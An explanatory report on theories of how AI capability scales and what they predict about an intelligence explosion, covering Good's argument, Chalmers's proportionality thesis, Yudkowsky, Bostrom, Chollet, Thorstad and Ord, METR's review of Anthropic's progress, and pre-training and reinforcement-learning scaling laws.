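# Theories of how AI capability scales, and what each predicts about an intelligence explosion

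## What an intelligence explosion is and how one would be recognised

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress speeds up dramatically. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, arguing that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The idea has become a practical question now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and researchers have begun to estimate how much this help contributes to the next generation of systems. Their estimates differ mainly because they disagree about how AI capability responds to chips, data, better algorithms and research effort.

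### Four terms that are easy to confuse

The term "intelligence explosion" has two meanings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a property of an equation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and reads the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop fitting at some earlier date. Without a qualifier, the phrase is best kept for the first, looser sense. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

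The term "recursive self-improvement" is even vaguer. Ord uses it for anything from AI giving human researchers a little help to AI doing all the research, whether or not progress speeds up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an account of an outside review of Anthropic, reserves the term for a system that develops its own successor with no human involvement. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, calls the modest kind weak recursion and the fully autonomous kind strong recursion. Weak recursion is the historical norm. For example, smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Weak recursion can continue for a very long time without full automation, lasting acceleration or an explosion.

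Full automation of AI research means that AI does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from automatability, the point at which AI could match human researchers' improvements at the same cost. Companies might keep employing people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

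Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. Suppose automated researchers do ten times as much work as the human staff did, but new ideas become harder to find at just the rate that cancels the gains from better systems. Progress jumps to ten times its old pace and stays there. Acceleration depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research output, so it could happen while people still do part of the work. If every new model raised the output of a fixed human staff by a large enough margin, progress would speed up from model to model, though probably not for long, because the work that only humans could do would eventually limit the pace of the rest.

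Whether a steady tenfold speed-up counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Ord points out that it would deliver a decade of human-only progress every year, with many of the same dangers, although progress would follow the same curve, only faster. Five years of advances would arrive in six months, which seems to satisfy the looser definition. Chan and colleagues would exclude it, at least for the software route, because they require acceleration to be self-sustaining.

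Progress can also accelerate too slowly to deserve the name "intelligence explosion". Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency in twelve months, and each later doubling takes one percent less time than the one before. After ten years, a doubling would still take nearly eleven months. Mathematically, efficiency would reach infinity after a hundred years, so this growth meets the strict definition of an intelligence explosion, but for decades it would look nothing like one.

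### What goes into AI progress

Companies use chips in three ways. Training compute is the chip time used to train models for release. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. Inference compute is used to run finished models, for customers or, increasingly, as research assistants. A company with a fixed stock of chips can give more to one use only by taking from another. Data is the material that models learn from, such as internet text, demonstrations by experts, and practice tasks with checkable answers. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into capability, and researchers, human or artificial, improve them.

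Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, measures how little training compute the methods need to reach a given capability. If the compute needed falls to a third, *A* has tripled. In a simple version from Cunningham and colleagues, *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 because the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by *A*.

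In the baseline model, researchers and existing AI capability together produce better algorithms. Better algorithms and training compute produce more capability, which goes back into research. The strength of this loop depends on elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one percent more staff yields 0.6 percent more output, the elasticity is 0.6.

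The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that one percent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 1.2 percent, and that one percent more capability raises the pace of algorithmic improvement by 0.5 percent. The loop then has strength 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Algorithms also affect their own improvement directly, since past discoveries help with later ones but also use up the easy ideas. If the elasticity of this direct effect is 0.5, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

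When *A* is one percent higher, the absolute gain per month must also be one percent higher to keep the same percentage growth, so growth speeds up only if the total is above one. With a total of 1.1, the gain is about 1.1 percent higher, which is enough. Without the AI loop, the total in the example is only 0.5, so growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

### Three regimes of growth

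The same condition in symbols is $\dot{A} = kA^{\varepsilon}$, where $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which *A* improves, *k* is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the total elasticity. Each doubling of *A* then takes $2^{1-\varepsilon}$ times as long as the last. The three regimes look like this when the first doubling takes twelve months:

| Each doubling takes | Total elasticity | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 | Time for 30 |
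|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 1.15 | 6.5 years | 8.8 years | 9.6 years |
| the same time | 1 | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 0.86 | 16 years | 57 years | 164 years |

In the accelerating case, any number of later doublings fits within ten years, because the series 12 + 10.8 + 9.72 and so on adds up to 120 months. Thirty doublings multiply *A* by about a billion. In the fading case, progress never stops, but after ten years *A* has doubled about seven times and the next doubling takes two years.

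The elasticities in the table, such as 0.86 and 1.15, are close together by the standards of economic measurement, and Ord warns that it will be hard to tell from the rough measurements available which side of the border the true value is on.

Human population is an example from outside models of growth whose doublings got shorter. According to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more people inventing ways to farm. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied the idea to computing in 1985. In Ord's retelling, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the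 next takes one, then half a year, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

No real series ends that way. Davidson and colleagues expect every accelerating stretch to be the lower part of an S-curve, because returns fall as a system nears its physical limits. The acceleration may also end much sooner, a case Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, two algorithms might each account for half the compute used in training, with AI good at improving only one of them. Even if that one came to need no compute, the other would still need as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double.

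This makes an explosion hard to recognise from its early stages. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the third is accelerating, but Ord shows that if the pattern continued, the quantity would never reach infinity in finite time. Whether a quantity does so depends on the whole future course of the relation between *A* and its rate of improvement, which a short stretch of data cannot establish.

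### Speeding up on which scale?

Efficiency at least has a unit. Capability does not, and whether it is accelerating can depend on how one numbers it.

Two measures of AI capability dominate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains the appeal of the time horizon. Models soon outgrow any one benchmark, and scores on different benchmarks are not comparable, but rating each task by how long an expert needs puts one-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale.

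The ECI can rise by equal steps each year while the time horizon keeps doubling. A chart of the first then shows steady progress and a chart of the second bends sharply upward, though both describe the same models. Even the time horizon alone can be read in two ways. According to figures listed by Understanding AI, it rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, and from 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The later gain is fifteen times the earlier one in working time, but smaller in doublings, at two compared with a little over three.

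Ord uses chess ratings as a comparison. They are logarithms of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning. A program that gains the same number of rating points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so one could equally call its progress linear or exponential. Epoch AI does something similar for a mathematics index scaled to match the ECI, using a statistical model in which each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer to a given question by the same factor.

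If a measure reaches infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm, which makes the strict kind of explosion less dependent on the choice of scale. But some measures can reach infinity without the system having unlimited capability. A system that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, though Ord notes that it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

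Analysts choose a scale on which past progress looks like a straight line and then look for a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals does not count as acceleration. It finds that both measures had sped up since 2023, as had the mathematics index. A fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning problems that allow models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, although its record is short. The measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, which makes training easier. Analysts therefore also need to identify what is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the possibility that AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy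 grows much more slowly.

The usual remedy for the scale problem is to count how many years of past progress now happen in one year. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes acceleration this way, as many years of progress at the current rate compressed into months. If AI now moves ten times as fast along the same path it would have followed without the speed-up, the tenfold figure holds whatever scale is used to measure capability.

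The path is the weak point because, once models pass everything in the historical record, someone has to extend the old trend. The result depends on the scale, since a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. For example, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the ECI gain between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, two months apart, into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours to 87. METR's tasks at the time went up to only 16 hours, as Ord mentions, so there was no way to check the 87-hour figure directly.

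METR's review of Anthropic, published in November 2026, compared the company's recent progress with an earlier baseline. Anthropic's models had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a passage quoted in Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the baseline years may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

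Two years of progress in one year is a real acceleration, but it falls well short of years of progress in months. It also doesn't show whether the acceleration would sustain itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Hyperdimensional objects that inference compute, which runs the AI assistants, has also grown enormously since the baseline period. Because this outside input was still rising, measuring what AI contributes on its own would require holding the supply of chips fixed.

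### The test case

The theories can be compared using a thought experiment in which AI does all AI research from tomorrow and the total stock of chips stays fixed. Companies may shift chips between training, experiments and inference. No human researchers make up for what the AI cannot do. This report calls this scenario the test case.

Davidson and colleagues separate two questions that the test case raises: how large the initial speed-up is when AI takes over, and whether progress then accelerates. The initial change in the workforce could be huge. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. A model uses very roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. That makes the chips equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems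 would cost no more to run than today's and that every inference chip would be used for research.

In their example for the second question, the efficiency of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They derive the 76 percent from estimates of the returns to research (*r*), which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what is now a year's progress takes about five weeks.

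The calculation starts from today's pace and assumes that millions of new researchers make no immediate difference, which biases it towards slowness. It also ignores any shortage of experiment compute or data and keeps *r* constant through all nine doublings, which biases it towards speed, perhaps by a lot.

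## The original argument and its premise about returns to intelligence

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His premise was that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also design better machines, and he concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

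Most of this is sound. If people built the first such machine, and it is better at design than they are, it should be able to build something better than itself, and its successor should be able to do the same. But the total gain can stay small even if every machine is better than the last. If the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, the second is 5 percent more intelligent than the first, and the gains keep halving, no machine in the series will ever be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the people who built the first one.

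Good's argument therefore works only if a given gain in intelligence yields at least an equal gain in the ability to design intelligence, a premise he did not state.

### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) made the premise explicit and called it the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker can build a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, steps of 10 percent reach it in 49 generations. Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold for only one type of AI, and only for enough generations to reach that level.

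Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It works for any ability if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems with that ability. His example is programming. An explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of the world only if other abilities, such as the ability to do science, rose with it, and Chalmers treats whether they would as an open question.

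Whether the thesis holds also depends on the choice of scale. If each machine scores 10 percent higher than the last on one scale, its score on the logarithm of that scale rises by a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the previous score, so the thesis holds on the first scale and fails on the second. Chalmers accepts this and limits the argument to scales that match our intuitions about intelligence, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

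Proportional gains also don't determine how long each generation takes. If every generation takes three months, 49 of them take about 12 years, and growth is exponential at a constant rate. If the first takes three months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all 49 take about two and a half years. Chalmers's argument for speed rests on a separate assumption, that AI systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains.

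Ord shows how much depends on this second assumption. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, capability never reaches infinity at a finite date, however large the gain per generation. If generations shorten fast enough, even small and diminishing gains are enough to reach infinity by a finite date, provided that they add up without limit. Since training a new AI system will always take some time, Ord thinks that growth to infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than most growth models imply. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but only if the percentage gains increase from one generation to the next, which the proportionality thesis does not guarantee.

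### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the premise quantitative by asking how much more cognitive ability an AI would gain by putting its cognitive work into larger or faster hardware and better algorithms. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

He explained it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The key number was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Below 1 the reaction levels off, and above 1 it grows by itself. Yudkowsky describes three scenarios for AI:

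- **Well below 1.** Each round of work returns only its logarithm. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.9 units, and adding those to the original 1,000 raises the next return by less than 0.01. Self-improvement fizzles out.
- **Slightly above 1.** AI behaves like the world economy, in which people have long reinvested their discoveries at a roughly exponential pace. Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work.
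- **Far above 1.** AI improves itself much faster than any human institution has, because it can change its own "brain" and people cannot.

Yudkowsky supports the third scenario partly with evidence from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence do not seem to have become drastically harder. But this evidence is about evolution adding to brains, which is very different from AI systems improving AI.

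The reactor also shows why delays matter. Its *k* was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of other particles. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, new code can bring gains quickly, while a new chip factory takes years to do so, and Yudkowsky's fast scenario begins with the quick gains.

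### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same idea into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence. *O* is optimisation power, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. *R* is recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. In these terms, Good's missing premise is a claim about how *O* and *R* change as *I* rises.

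Suppose that AI does all the research and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence. Everything then depends on recalcitrance. If the first doubling of intelligence takes a year in each case, the formula gives these results:

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Rate of growth proportional to | Time until intelligence is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion | $I^2$ | just under 2 years |
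| stays constant | $I$ | 10 years |
| rises with its square root | $\sqrt{I}$ | 74 years |
| rises in proportion | a constant | 999 years |

In the top row, intelligence would reach infinity after exactly two years. The bottom row shows linear growth, in which the AI's extra effort only just makes up for the extra difficulty.

Bostrom favoured the top row. In his version, as Thorstad (2024) describes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the gain is a thousandfold after 17.9 months and infinite after 18. Bostrom also gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as that AI could run on more hardware or learn from much larger collections of text. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of that chapter, fairly objects that such gains come only once and have probably been used up already. If so, the case for an explosion rests mostly on a huge rise in optimisation power.

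Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, similarly criticizes Bostrom's other reasons. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a single insight might lead to superintelligence, but Thorstad argues that without evidence that this is likely, the suggestion only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

### Is intelligence in the brain?

François Chollet, creator of the AI programming library Keras, rejected the premise at a more basic level in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence belongs to a whole system of body, culture, tools and environment. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as speeding up a conveyor belt does little for a factory whose other machines stay the same. He pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over the world. It took a whole civilisation to develop AI, and Chollet thought a single AI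 could no more build its successor than a single person could.

Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that chimpanzees also depend on their environment, yet humans became far more capable. He argued that the differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. He also argued that a mind could need some experience of the world without needing decades of it. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what human players had learned over centuries.

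I find the comparison with chimpanzees the stronger of these replies.

Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times, but many questions in AI research need slow experiments on real models.

Yudkowsky also guessed that AI progress would go perhaps 50 times faster if researchers thought a thousand times faster, but at most five times faster if today's researchers had computers a thousand times as fast. These rough guesses correspond to elasticities of about 0.57 for researchers' speed and at most 0.23 for computing. So even a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion argument expected progress to rise much less than proportionally with either input alone.

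### Does science only keep pace?

Chollet's other objection, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), is that science progresses at a roughly linear pace although the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because the easy discoveries are made first. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Each researcher in turn picked the best remaining discoveries they could make with a fixed amount of effort. On average the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

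Chollet then modelled an AI that uses each discovery to speed up its search for the next. In this model, each discovery matters less than the last by a constant factor, so the AI's total knowledge and its speed both approach a ceiling. Because the discoveries keep shrinking while the speed is limited, progress falls towards zero. The AI could still accelerate at first if there were enough big discoveries to make.

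The result depends heavily on the constant factor, which the simulation doesn't really support. Impact fell by 61 percent from the first researcher to the second but by only 21 percent from the second to the third. A slower decline could keep the AI accelerating for much longer. The model also assumes a fixed pool of discoveries, though Chollet argues that new fields would not change the outcome because they also become harder to find.

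Yudkowsky broadly agrees that scientific progress has recently been linear, but he blames human institutions, whose problems a single AI would not share. Thorstad thinks the difficulty lies in the research problems themselves. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch are caught first, no matter who is fishing. If Thorstad is right, AIs doing research will face the same rising difficulty, and the question is whether their numbers and abilities will grow fast enough to make up for it.

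### How much evidence the premise has

Thorstad mainly argues that advocates of an explosion have to show that high returns would last through many rounds of improvement. Growth that looks explosive often stops. For example, a 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population in 2026.

Chalmers offered one historical example to support the proportionality thesis. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to invent a computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able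 to design a computer.

Thorstad's evidence comes from tasks such as chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, works out that if machine design has similar returns, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. It would then rise only slightly faster than linearly, and there would be no explosion.

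Chess and Go are weaker evidence than they seem, because steady gains on their logarithmic rating scales are exponential gains in playing strength. Progress also came from better algorithms as well as hardware, and better algorithms are what AI researchers would be looking for. Yudkowsky points out that Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's earlier Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power.

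### Chips that help to design chips

Computer chips offer a harder test, because engineers have long used computers to design better chips. Chip performance doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because research effort rose eighteenfold, according to economists Thorstad cites. If better chips had raised design ability in full proportion, a constant number of engineers could have sustained that pace.

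This undermines Bostrom's argument that recalcitrance was falling. He had assumed that roughly constant effort produced the steady doubling. If so, each unit of effort must have yielded ever larger gains, and growth in AI's effort as well would cause an explosion. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

Whether the effort needed for each improvement was rising depends on how improvement is measured. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years while transistor counts doubled every two years, so the effort per doubling also rose eighteenfold. But those doublings multiplied the count by about three million, and the number of transistors added each year grew by the same factor, so the effort per extra transistor fell enormously. Bostrom's formula uses the effort per unit of intelligence, so Thorstad's conclusion also depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly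 than transistor counts.

The chip record also gives a threshold for acceleration. Research effort rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings of chip performance, so each doubling took roughly 14 percent more effort than the one before. If AI engineers ran on the chips they designed, progress would speed up as long as each doubling added more than 14 percent to their research effort. Twice the computing power could run twice as many engineers, which seems to clear the threshold easily. Yudkowsky gives a similar reply to people who simply extend the old trend, arguing that the pace of chip progress depends on the engineers, so faster engineers should speed it up.

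But extra engineers often duplicate each other's work, and new chips need factories, which take time to build however many engineers there are. The 14 percent figure also comes from a period before the physical limits on shrinking transistors became severe, and it applies to hardware rather than AI software.

### What the argument predicts in the test case

Good's original argument predicts an explosion in the test case as soon as AI is clearly better than human researchers. Bostrom's formula is consistent with every row of the table. With a fixed stock of chips, the AI can't take the slow route of building new factories, but it can still improve its own algorithms.

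Recent models make the premise easier to measure by using algorithmic efficiency in place of intelligence. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour grows in proportion to efficiency. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also become more intelligent.

Yudkowsky mentions a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. He takes it as evidence that one better mind can outperform many weaker ones. The game is also a reason to doubt that twice as many copies of the same AI would do twice as much useful research.

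Suppose, though, that they did. If each doubling of efficiency took 50 percent more research than the last, the next doubling would take 25 percent less time, and progress would accelerate. If each took two and a half times as much research as the last, the next doubling would take 25 percent longer, and progress would slow down. Good's premises are compatible with both cases, as are the examples of Turing, chess and human evolution. We can only tell which case holds by measuring AI research itself.

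## Scaling laws: what more training compute buys

Since 2020, AI developers have had formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of data and compute used to train it. Researchers find these laws by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The laws cover one step in the feedback loop, from compute to capability, which is probably the best-measured step.

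In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The usual measure of its performance is the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 3, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5 percent, and at a loss of 2 about 14 percent. The loss cannot reach zero, because text is not fully predictable.

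### Kaplan's law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose:

$$L = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here *C* is training compute, and $C_c$ is a constant of about $3.1 \times 10^8$ petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations). The formula assumes that the developer divides compute optimally between a bigger model and more text. The exponent is 0.076 when only model size limits performance and 0.095 when only data does. The exponent matters more than $C_c$, which depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens.

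Because the exponent is only 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute ($2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$). For example, the formula gives a loss of 6 for a ten-millionth of a petaflop-day and 3 for a tenth of one. Doubling compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 percent.

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pre-training a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and much of the progress between the two models came from that increase.

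### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and by 2021 the largest models had hundreds of billions of parameters, but most had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the training schedule. Training makes large adjustments to a model early on and small ones at the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, when a model is worse than it would be if its training had been planned to stop there.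 This made training on less text look less effective than it is, which distorted their advice on how to balance size and data. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their claim with a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

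Their formula adds a floor that Kaplan's lacks:

$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is unpredictable. The other two terms are the added loss from a finite model and from finite training. Training compute is about $6ND$ operations.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published constants were wrong. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents made the errors worse.

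| | *E* | *a* | *b* | *α* | *β* | Best number of tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The corrected formula agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A company that will run a model for millions of users has a reason to train a smaller model on more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

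The floor changes the answer to the worked example. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor of 1.82, so no amount of compute could halve it. More compute can shrink only the excess over the floor. If model and data grow in the best proportion, the excess falls roughly as compute to the power −0.18, so halving it takes about 49 times the compute. A thousand times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss to 1.86 and raise the typical probability of the right token from 13.9 to 15.5 percent.

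The floor on the loss is extrapolated from one mix of text, and its standard error of 0.03 is about a fifth of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a floor in their data but expected one, since the loss has to flatten before it reaches zero.

### Poor returns or steady progress?

Ord thinks these curves show terrible returns. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, then under Kaplan's law the compute needed rises with the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3 in problems they consider practical to solve. Ord adds that researchers tend to draw the curves on logarithmic axes, which hide how shallow the curves are. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and in most areas of life we would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

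Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a more encouraging picture. They developed the method behind the ECI, and fitted a single capability score to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no information about compute or release dates. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and found that the score rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of training compute:

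$$\text{capability} = 0.168 \ln C + \text{constant}$$

Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 units. On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so closing that gap with unchanged methods would take around 500 times the compute. The slope is uncertain because each family has only four models. At the lowest of the three slopes, 0.12, it would take about 6,000 times the compute, and at the highest, 0.20, about 200 times.

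The two readings are compatible because they describe the same curve. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, each equal gain requires a constant multiple of the compute needed for the one before, which is Ord's complaint. Progress still looks steady as long as someone keeps increasing compute by that multiple.

The value of more training compute depends on what it lets a model do, and the loss is a poor guide to that. Ho and colleagues also fitted a relation between their capability score and METR's time horizon, in which each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. Combined with the relation between compute and the capability score, this implies that the time horizon should grow roughly as compute to the power 0.62. A tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by 11 percent under Kaplan's law, adds 0.39 to the capability score and makes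 the time horizon about four times as long. The last figure is rough, because the models used to fit the relation between capability and time horizon differ in much more than their training compute.

Ord grants that scaling could still be a good investment. Early systems cost little compared with what a large company could afford, and a model's financial value may rise much faster than its accuracy.

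For an intelligence explosion, the useful quantity is how much a given increase in compute raises research output, which doesn't depend on how capability is measured. If ten times the training compute produced a model that doubled research output, research output would grow as compute to the power 0.3. With capability measured by accuracy, the elasticity of accuracy with respect to compute might be 0.05, and that of research output with respect to accuracy would then be 6. With time horizons, the figures would be 0.62 and about 0.49. Both pairs multiply to about 0.3. A tiny exponent on the loss is therefore not evidence against an explosion by itself, because research output could respond strongly to small improvements in loss.

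### Reinforcement learning

These laws describe pre-training. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its answer passes a check. RL produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues calculate that someone who extrapolated the capability trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, probably because of these models.

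The most extensive published study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and fitted this curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{R_{max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

*R* is the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed, and $R_0$ is its starting value. $R_{max}$ is a ceiling, $C_{mid}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* were 1, nine times $C_{mid}$ would give 90 percent of the possible gain and 99 times would give 99 percent. For a fixed model and fixed training data, more RL compute eventually adds almost no further gain.

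Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger gain than many better-known tricks produced. A larger model also had a higher ceiling.

This is still a small study by industry standards. In July 2025 xAI, the maker of Grok, had 200,000 GPUs in its main data centre. Ignoring differences between chips, they could have completed the run's 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour.

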